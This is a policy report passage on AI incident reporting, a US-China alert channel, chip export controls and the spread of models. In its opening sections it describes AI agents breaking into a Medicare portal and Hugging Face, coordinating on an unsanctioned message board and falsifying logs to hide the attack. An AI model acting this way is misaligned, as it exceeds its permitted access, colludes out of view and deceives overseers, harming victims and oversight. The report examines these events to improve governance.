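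Apparently nobody knew about the break-in for the first 54 of the 83 days, and OpenAI then knew for 29 days before it told Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it was "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the company's statement and press reports. After OpenAI emailed a public inbox, the government took nine days to get the news to the prime minister's office. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the responsible minister admitted staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes.

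A reporting deadline normally starts when a company discovers an incident, so it could have shortened only the 29 days after discovery. The 54 days before discovery may have mattered more. The Medicare break-in came about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a company that had noticed the break-in might have tightened its controls in time to prevent the attack.

### Hugging Face discovered the attack first

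OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that the agents were probably its own, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

OpenAI published its report on 26 August, together with an independent investigation by METR. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Any developer running large groups of agents would have wanted to know this in July, but the full account came out more than five weeks after OpenAI's discovery.

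### No law clearly required a warning

Australian law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, in the worst cases within 12 hours. Organisations that lose control of personal information must tell the people affected if serious harm is likely. Both duties fall on the owner of the system or data, not on the intruder, presumably because legislators expected intruders to be criminals who wouldn't report themselves. Computer intrusion is a crime in Australia, and a government taskforce is examining whether anyone broke the law, but the ban on intrusion doesn't require the intruder to warn the victim.

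International law includes a duty to warn, but it binds states rather than companies. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in Albanian waters, because it found that Albania must have known about them. By analogy, the US government might owe another country a warning about an American company's agent. No court has ruled on such a case, and the duty would depend on whether the government knew about the agent. No federal AI law required OpenAI to inform the government.

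California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in actual harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such deception.

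The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Medicare agent injured nobody, and the blocks it evaded were Australia's, not OpenAI's, so the case does not fit any of the four kinds of incident.

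The Hugging Face attack might fit the fourth. The agents tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs, according to Reuters, as cited by VOA. But the developer could argue that the agents were deceiving Hugging Face, or that the attack did not show a higher catastrophic risk.

New York's 72-hour deadline, which starts in January, applies to the same four kinds of incident. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a broader definition, which included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That clause might have covered an agent that breaks into a government server when asked to look up health spending, but it is not in the amended law.

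The EU code of practice sets the deadline for a first report according to the type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Staged reporting addresses OpenAI's explanation for its delay, because a developer doesn't have to finish investigating before it gives a warning. The code probably still did not cover the Medicare case, because the breach was hardly serious in the code's sense, the agent was internal, and the AI Act largely exempts research on models not yet on the market.

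China has the shortest deadlines, but they come from a general cybersecurity rule that has applied since November 2025. The operator of a network in China must report a "relatively major" incident within four hours, or one hour if the network is critical infrastructure. As in Australia, the duty falls on the operator of the breached system. The thresholds include data leaks affecting more than a million people and losses above five million yuan, and the Medicare breach fell far below them.

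| Rule | Who receives the report? | Latest date for Medicare, if the rule had applied | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 27 August | No: no injury, and no deception of OpenAI |
| New York's RAISE Act | State authorities | 15 August | No: same definition, and not yet in force |
| EU code of practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 17 August, as a serious cyber breach | Probably not: minor harm, internal agent |
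| China's incident rule | Chinese cyberspace authorities | 11 September, within hours of the agency's finding the email | No: foreign network, minor harm |
| What OpenAI did | Services Australia's public inbox | 10 September | Voluntary |

A more serious incident would expose another problem, because all four rules require reports only to authorities in the jurisdiction that wrote them. California's emergency office may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. If an American company's AI agent shut down a hospital in Melbourne and patients died, the company would have to tell the California office, which would have no duty to tell the Australian government.

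On 16 September, six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware observed that none appeared to cover the Medicare case. OpenAI puts cases that affect a third party on what it calls its "Slow Track". Giving a victim time to repair its system is a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the victim.

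### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is the only arrangement in which the US or China has promised to set up a direct line to a foreign government about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the proposal. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes it as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi agreed on the channel within a week of the proposal.

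In the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026), the U.S. and Chinese governments each describe the promised channel in one sentence, and neither defines an "incident". The channel was not yet operating in mid-November. Three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials (VOA, 2026).

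Suppose an American company's AI agent, while doing an internal task, enters the control network of a Chinese electricity supplier. If the company notices, it may not have to tell the US government. VOA quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who says that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, Washington would have nothing to tell Beijing unless the company volunteered the information or an intelligence agency found it.

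Washington would then have to decide whether the case was serious enough for an alert. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could be a trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare and Hugging Face systems had been in China, both break-ins would have met Triolo's trigger, but Medicare would clearly not have met Chan's, and Hugging Face probably wouldn't have either. Triolo's lower trigger would produce many more alerts, some of them trivial, but that is worth accepting for extreme risks because a government could learn of an agent while it was still inside the network and before it had broken anything.

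The alert would also have to reach someone who can understand it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. An engineer at a safety institute could assess the technical evidence but would need someone on call with access to the president.

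Beijing would then have to believe the message. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" (quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. An alert would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim had found the intruder and gave the times and network addresses involved, which the victim could check against its own logs. Evidence that the company had shut the agent down would also help. The two governments could agree in advance on what an alert should contain without settling their larger disputes.

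A working hotline is useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined a secure call between the two defence chiefs. Chinese officials have tended to see such contacts as something to withhold when relations are bad, which is when a warning about a runaway AI agent would be most likely to look like a lie.

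The Shenzhen summit on 19 November brought no sign that the channel had opened. Bessent did not mention it in The Straits Times' account of his interview the next day, and neither did Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Speaking about American technology in September, Trump had already told reporters that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Almost any useful alert sent through the channel would reveal something about that technology.

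### Planning for the failure

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that improvised responses like these are predictable. Company policies focus on preventing harm through tests, release conditions and limits on use. They contain much less about how companies, governments and the operators of critical systems should respond together when prevention fails.

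Very good prevention can still fail. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous episodes, and each episode is independent of the others. Over 100 episodes, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Mengesha argues that an extra dollar may now do more good if spent on response rather than prevention, because so little has been spent on response. Mengesha does not conclude that companies should spend less on prevention.

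The paper explains the neglect as a public-goods problem. If OpenAI pays for a team that can warn any government within a day, OpenAI bears the cost and the embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to governments and other companies' customers. Each company would rather the others paid. A company also gains from staying vague about what it would do, since a published promise limits its choices later. Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which groups had to contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When players did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate.

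The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do in each scenario, what would trigger that response and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Organizations with good plans could get easier access to public contracts or computing power, and a company could forfeit a bond if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

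Planning for the scenario "our agent has entered a foreign government's system" would have been useful in August 2026. OpenAI would have needed to name a contact in each country where it does business, and Australia would probably have discovered that its contact was an inbox that staff checked once a day. This exercise takes little effort even without bonds or rewards, and Mengesha suggests that sharing plans openly may improve coordination considerably without a legal commitment. But the case for the registry is theoretical, and nobody has tried it on frontier AI. A plan would not have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI apparently did not notice the break-in, and a registry run by one government would need foreign agencies to trust that government with information about their weaknesses.

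### What nuclear accidents and epidemics teach

Mengesha takes nuclear safety and health emergencies as models, and both have international notification rules with a long record.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If radioactive material from an accident could cross a border and affect another country's safety, a state must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then add details as they emerge. Each state names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps one available around the clock.

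The convention leaves it to the state where an accident happened to judge first whether it must be reported, and sets no penalty for failing to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. European researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility and no country has reported an accident that would explain the cloud. The convention also doesn't require states to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

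Under the International Health Regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess a possible health emergency. It then has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious impact on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of spreading to other countries, and it carries a significant risk of leading to restrictions on travel or trade.

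The health rules' test works much better on the Medicare facts than the AI laws do, because it is based on what an event may lead to, while the AI laws are based mostly on how many people it has already hurt. The impact was not serious, but the event was certainly unusual. Tom's Hardware relays a BBC report that it was believed to be the first known breach of a government system by rogue AI agents. It could also "spread", since the same model could do the same thing to another country's servers, and OpenAI's agents did break into another system within weeks. Those two yes answers would have been enough to require notice.

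Even with the right test, governments were sometimes slow to use it. The WHO learned about the first known cases of COVID-19 on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website, and had to ask China for confirmation. China replied on 3 January, later than the 24 hours the rules allow. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence days before a team in Shanghai published it on 11 January. Officials had reason to fear the consequences of reporting outbreaks openly. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days.

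The health regulations partly make up for governments' reluctance to report by allowing the WHO to act on unofficial reports, including news stories, and ask the government concerned to verify them. The nuclear system relies less on government reports because neighbouring countries can measure radiation for themselves. An intrusion by an AI agent leaves traces mainly in the victim's logs and the developer's records, and Services Australia had apparently not noticed its intruder in almost three months. An AI notification system would therefore depend more on developers' honesty than the health or nuclear system does, unless victims became much better at detecting intrusions or outside evaluators could read the developers' records.

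### Does a warning give too much away?

A company may fear that a report will reveal a vulnerability before anyone has fixed it, show competitors how its models work, or lead to a police investigation. The Australian government is considering whether to refer OpenAI's case to the police, so the company's lawyers could reasonably wonder whether a quicker and fuller email would have helped a prosecution.

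Fear of exposing vulnerabilities is a weak reason not to tell the victim. The flaw was in Services Australia's own system, and until it knew about the flaw, anyone else who found it could use it. Security researchers have long told the owner privately and published later, often after 90 days. A first warning can be very short, giving the time, the system, the access gained and whether the AI agent is still active, without revealing the model's architecture. California also exempts incident reports from its public-records law.

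The objection is much stronger when the recipient is a government that carries out cyberattacks itself. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to a ministry within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found in 2023 that the ministry shared them with bodies linked to China's main intelligence service. American agencies also keep some vulnerabilities secret for their own use. If OpenAI's agents discovered a new vulnerability in software that hospitals use everywhere, an alert describing it to Beijing could lead to the kind of attack it was meant to prevent. The two governments could limit alerts to incidents that affect the other's networks or are still under way, and leave out the method unless the victim needs it to expel the agent. Triolo also says the channel's durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

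In the United States, aviation rules reduce pilots' fear of being punished for reporting their mistakes. Pilots can report confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, except for crimes and accidents. An AI law could similarly reduce fines for a developer that reported an agent's break-in within, say, three days of discovery, while leaving the victim free to claim damages. Full immunity would go too far, since a company could then test agents carelessly on the open internet and avoid punishment by reporting any break-ins.

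Australia has an early chance to write such a rule, because its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The law could require any company doing business there to tell a named office, open 24 hours a day, when its AI agent gains unauthorised access to an Australian system. Parliament could pass this without US agreement, but Australia would also need a way to detect incidents that companies fail to report. It had none in June 2026, and learned of the break-in only because OpenAI reviewed its own records and chose to send an email.

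## Can the trade in AI chips and computing power be overseen across borders?

The hardware that AI agents run on is much easier to find than the traces the agents leave. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Governments already control the trade in these chips across borders, which they do for hardly anything else in frontier AI.

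### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers outside China use for frontier models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC uses light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds. TSMC or another packaging firm then joins the chip to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply data fast enough to keep the chip working. Server makers assemble the parts, and cloud companies install the servers in data centres.

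| Step | Who dominates it | What a refusal to supply would do |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Hold back new factories for advanced chips, over years |
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google (US); Huawei (China) | Deny a buyer the best current chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Leave a designer with nothing to sell |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | Limit how many AI chips a rival can finish |
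| Data centres | The US, then China | Cut off a customer within hours |

A single government can sometimes block a whole step of chip production, as the Dutch government has done by never letting ASML sell EUV machines to China. But controlling a bottleneck doesn't always bring political power. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that Europe bargains weakly despite having ASML because it has no cohesive semiconductor policy.

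The United States can regulate most of these steps even when they happen abroad. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export law to a chip made in Taiwan if the factory used American tools or software, as advanced factories do. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the law still applies after a foreign company builds the chip into its own server. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports within the US Commerce Department, also put export controls on HBM. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the aim as delaying China's development of both advanced AI and its own semiconductor industry.

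These controls restrict supply, and they weaken once the goods arrive. ASML keeps some leverage over its customers because lithography machines need regular servicing, but Nvidia's chips can run for years without its help.

Estimates of how much AI computing power each country has are rough. Epoch AI, a research group, counted about 500 large AI computing clusters in early 2025 and found that the United States had around 75% of their combined performance and China around 15%. The count covered perhaps 10 to 20% of the world total, and companies have built much more since.

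### How many chips does a frontier model take?

The H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that developers often use for training. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, and about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip does:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

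To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California, New York and South Korea, a developer therefore needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

With servers and cooling, these chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. A developer with twice as much time would need half as many chips, and one with chips two and a half times as fast would need about 13,000. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 3,200 H100s running for 90 days.

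So an overseer of frontier training could ignore university clusters and ordinary server rooms and look for sites with several thousand chips. There are probably hundreds of these in the world. The overseer would also need to know which sites are connected by fast links, because a developer can split a training run between them. If Epoch's shares are still roughly right, most of the sites are in the United States, where export law does not apply to an American company's own training.

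The same overseer would see very little of distillation or of how people use finished models, since both take far fewer chips.

### Which chips China may buy

The United States first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, which calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would deny export licenses for such chips and began reviewing applications case by case.

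Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the US conditions for exporting H200 chips to China. Exports could not reduce the supply for US customers, and shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity the seller shipped to US customers. Buyers had to follow screening procedures, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips' performance and security, and the government charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the US. None of these conditions required buyers to test for dangerous abilities in the models they trained.

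According to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026, while Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. By the arithmetic above, the approved chips could do at least 27 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Tencent's share of 150,000 chips would be enough for four.

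But Goel (2026), in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, cautions that it was unclear how many of the approved chips had shipped. The Chinese government was slow to let them in because it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic processors. The Financial Express reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. A company with 10,000 H200s would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

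On 17 November, Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China and gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had already largely refused to accept them. So for much of 2026, the Chinese government was probably limiting these sales more than the US government was.

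### Renting chips in a third country

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that sold computing time to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest.

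On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), to close this route. The rule took effect three days later, and two of its changes matter most here.

The first applies to data centres everywhere. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the data centre receiving them will provide "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from a group of countries under American arms embargoes, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The licence requirement also covers chips already in place if their owner later starts serving these customers. Data centres that were already serving them before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

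"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it handles in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this is the capacity of about 750 H100s or H200s. The limit is strict, since 750 such chips would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and over a year to reach even the EU's 10²⁵. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if a network lets them share resources and balance work as one system. A single large training run would need such a network, so a Chinese developer that spread one across 43 sites would exceed the limit even if it rented slightly less than that amount at each.

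The second change covers five countries where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted: Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Exporting advanced chips there now requires a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, in which case the exporter only has to file a monthly report. According to the National Law Review, the report lists the parties, destination, product, processing performance, quantity and date.

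BIS justifies the rule partly by saying that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. But the rule sorts customers by where their headquarters are and requires almost no information about what they train. An American company could train a model in Malaysia that has dangerous knowledge of pathogens, and BIS would learn how many chips the company had there but not what it had used them for. The rule treats only one use differently, and that use is harmless. Chinese companies may still rent chips for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see.

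### Who checks the customer's customer?

BIS has no inspectors in most of these data centres, so it relies on the exporter, who must keep records of how the data centre screens its customers and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. This gives an exporter such as Nvidia a reason to ask questions, but it could easily miss a false answer from a customer three contracts away.

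Chip export controls carry heavier penalties than any of the diplomatic forums. BIS can blacklist a company, and the US government says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports from them or downgrading their status under its export rules. A data centre cut off from Nvidia's next chips loses much of its business.

It is less certain that BIS has the legal power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed the legislation. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule had already banned these rentals. A data centre operator who relied on the old advice has good grounds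 to contest this claim, and a court could weaken the new control.

The politics are also unsettled. According to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. But the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the new rule. Controls that depend on which department has the most influence with the president are a poor basis for a long-term promise to another country.

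Host governments could check more directly. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, The Vanguard USA reports. An overseer could use those two figures to identify most of the sites large enough for a frontier training run, whoever owned them, but could not tell from them whether a site was training a model or answering customers' questions.

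### Smuggling and China's own chips

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled, because successful smuggling leaves no record. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 chips would matter to a single developer, and 140,000 are enough for four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

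Court cases give a firmer but smaller number. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, partly by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. The best-known current case shows how renting and smuggling can overlap. It involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that uses advanced chips to sell computing power to Chinese firms. US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China but have not published a finding. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November amid allegations about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to the company, according to WFTV.

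China also makes its own AI chips, mostly designed by Huawei. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to expose the same wafer several times with older equipment, which is slower and spoils more chips. They are also short of HBM. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei has since announced new generations of chips. But if he was right and each Huawei chip did half the useful work of an H100, 200,000 chips would still be enough for three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

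American controls can limit how many large models Chinese companies train, how often they experiment and how many users they serve, but they can't prevent China from training a model above the thresholds in current laws. An overseer who tracked only American chips would also miss more of China's computing power each year.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has also tried to bring allies into a common arrangement, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025. The State Department said the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use that reliance to exert pressure. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners that can compete with China on AI supply chains. Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026).

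Pax Silica's founding declaration is about investment and security of supply. According to the text quoted in Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*, the members intend to pursue joint ventures, protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern" and build trusted data centres and models. The declaration doesn't make access to chips depend on how the buyer uses them.

Ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The signatories agree that they need to protect the technologies behind AI supply chains and the infrastructure that carries them, such as ports, energy and communications networks. They also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department has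 proposed five.

The text comes closest to a safety condition in its definition of sensitive technologies, which includes those whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse could pose significant risks" to the participants' economic and national security. This phrase only helps define what the signatories should guard. It doesn't prohibit any use or require tests, reports or inspections, though a government could argue that training a model to design pathogens is a misuse of chips. One of the proposed working groups will deal with "SI security and resilience" and could draft a safety condition if its members wanted one.

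Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to the two tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain, were not among the first ten signatories. Taiwan had only observer status when Pax Silica began, and the Netherlands attended without signing, according to BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*. Anews, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco text a week after the others.

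The US also quickly showed that its trust in the signatories was limited. Singapore signed on 15 November, and the next day BIS put it on the list of five countries with a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the UAE now need a licence unless only pre-approved entities are involved, and that chip designers from Israel can't qualify for the easier of two approval routes. Partners that wanted a say in the rules did not get one in November. The US evidently intends to supervise the coalition's members as well as supply them.

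In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily echoes the foreign ministry's complaint about exclusive circles and accuses the declaration's signatories of blockading the AI supply chain.

### Does the lead buy time for safety?

John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Some people who worry about extreme risks support the controls for a related reason. If the controls kept Chinese developers nine months behind, an American developer could spend three extra months on safeguards and still be first.

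This works only if the developer spends the time on safety and its American competitors don't use that time to overtake it. Officials mostly present the lead as something to keep or extend, rather than as time for safety work. Export controls also don't restrain competition between American developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic can both buy Nvidia's chips. The controls may still slow down the least careful Chinese developer, which would be a benefit even if no American company pauses. This seems to be the more solid part of the argument.

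The opposing argument is that the controls make an agreement harder to reach. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero describes a "spiral of additional export controls" that Beijing needs to stop. China has some strong countermeasures. It could again restrict rare earths, and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was due to expire later in November. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, disputes over minerals will occupy officials who might have discussed AI incidents.

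The evidence that export controls harm talks on AI safety is mixed. Trump and Xi met three days after BIS announced the rule, and Xi still called for more communication on AI safety. One new control did not end the talks, though it is unlikely to have helped them.

The United States could also offer to relax chip controls in exchange for safety commitments, but a restriction gives leverage only while the other side wants it lifted and believes that this could happen. In September, Bessent left chip controls out of his proposal for an incident channel, so the United States did not try to trade them for safety. When it relaxed the control on the H200, it asked for a tariff. Beijing also valued that offer less than Washington had assumed, since most of the chips got no further than Hong Kong. Access to newer chips might be worth more, but its value will probably fall each year as Huawei's chips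 improve, and every new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to switch to them. Anyone who wants to trade chips for safety commitments should therefore want to do it soon.

BIS could start without a treaty because it already reviews these licences one by one. It could require a buyer of several thousand chips to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, test the resulting model for biological and cyber capabilities, and report serious incidents. Chinese companies might refuse, and BIS could not easily tell whether a company that agreed was being honest. Chinese companies could also fairly object unless American companies filed the same reports about their data centres in the United States, where most of the world's largest training runs probably take place.

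## What happens when powerful models spread across borders?

Export controls on chips can slow the training of new models, but they do nothing about models that already exist. An existing model's abilities can spread beyond its developer in four ways. The developer can sell access through its own servers or publish the weights. Another developer can distil the model by training a new one on its answers, or someone can steal the weights.

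| Route | What the recipient gets | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Answers that have passed the developer's filters | Yes, within hours, except for answers already given |
| Open-weight release | The whole model | No |
| Distillation | Some of the abilities, in a different model | No, though it can cut off the supply of further answers |
| Theft of weights | The whole model, possibly a version without safeguards | Only if police recover every copy |

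Neither the developer nor its government can add a filter to a copy of a model that has been downloaded, distilled or stolen. So a closed model's safeguards keep a capability from attackers only until they can get a similar model without those safeguards.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. It combines many benchmarks into one index and, for each day, finds the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is generous, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in only 5% of random resamplings of the scores. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months.

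The true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. The index also leaves out unreleased closed models, which include some of the companies' strongest.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, looks only at hacking. It finds that leading open models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The strongest open model tested, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, was released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.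 The simulated network had no defenders, so neither result shows what the model could do against a well-protected target.

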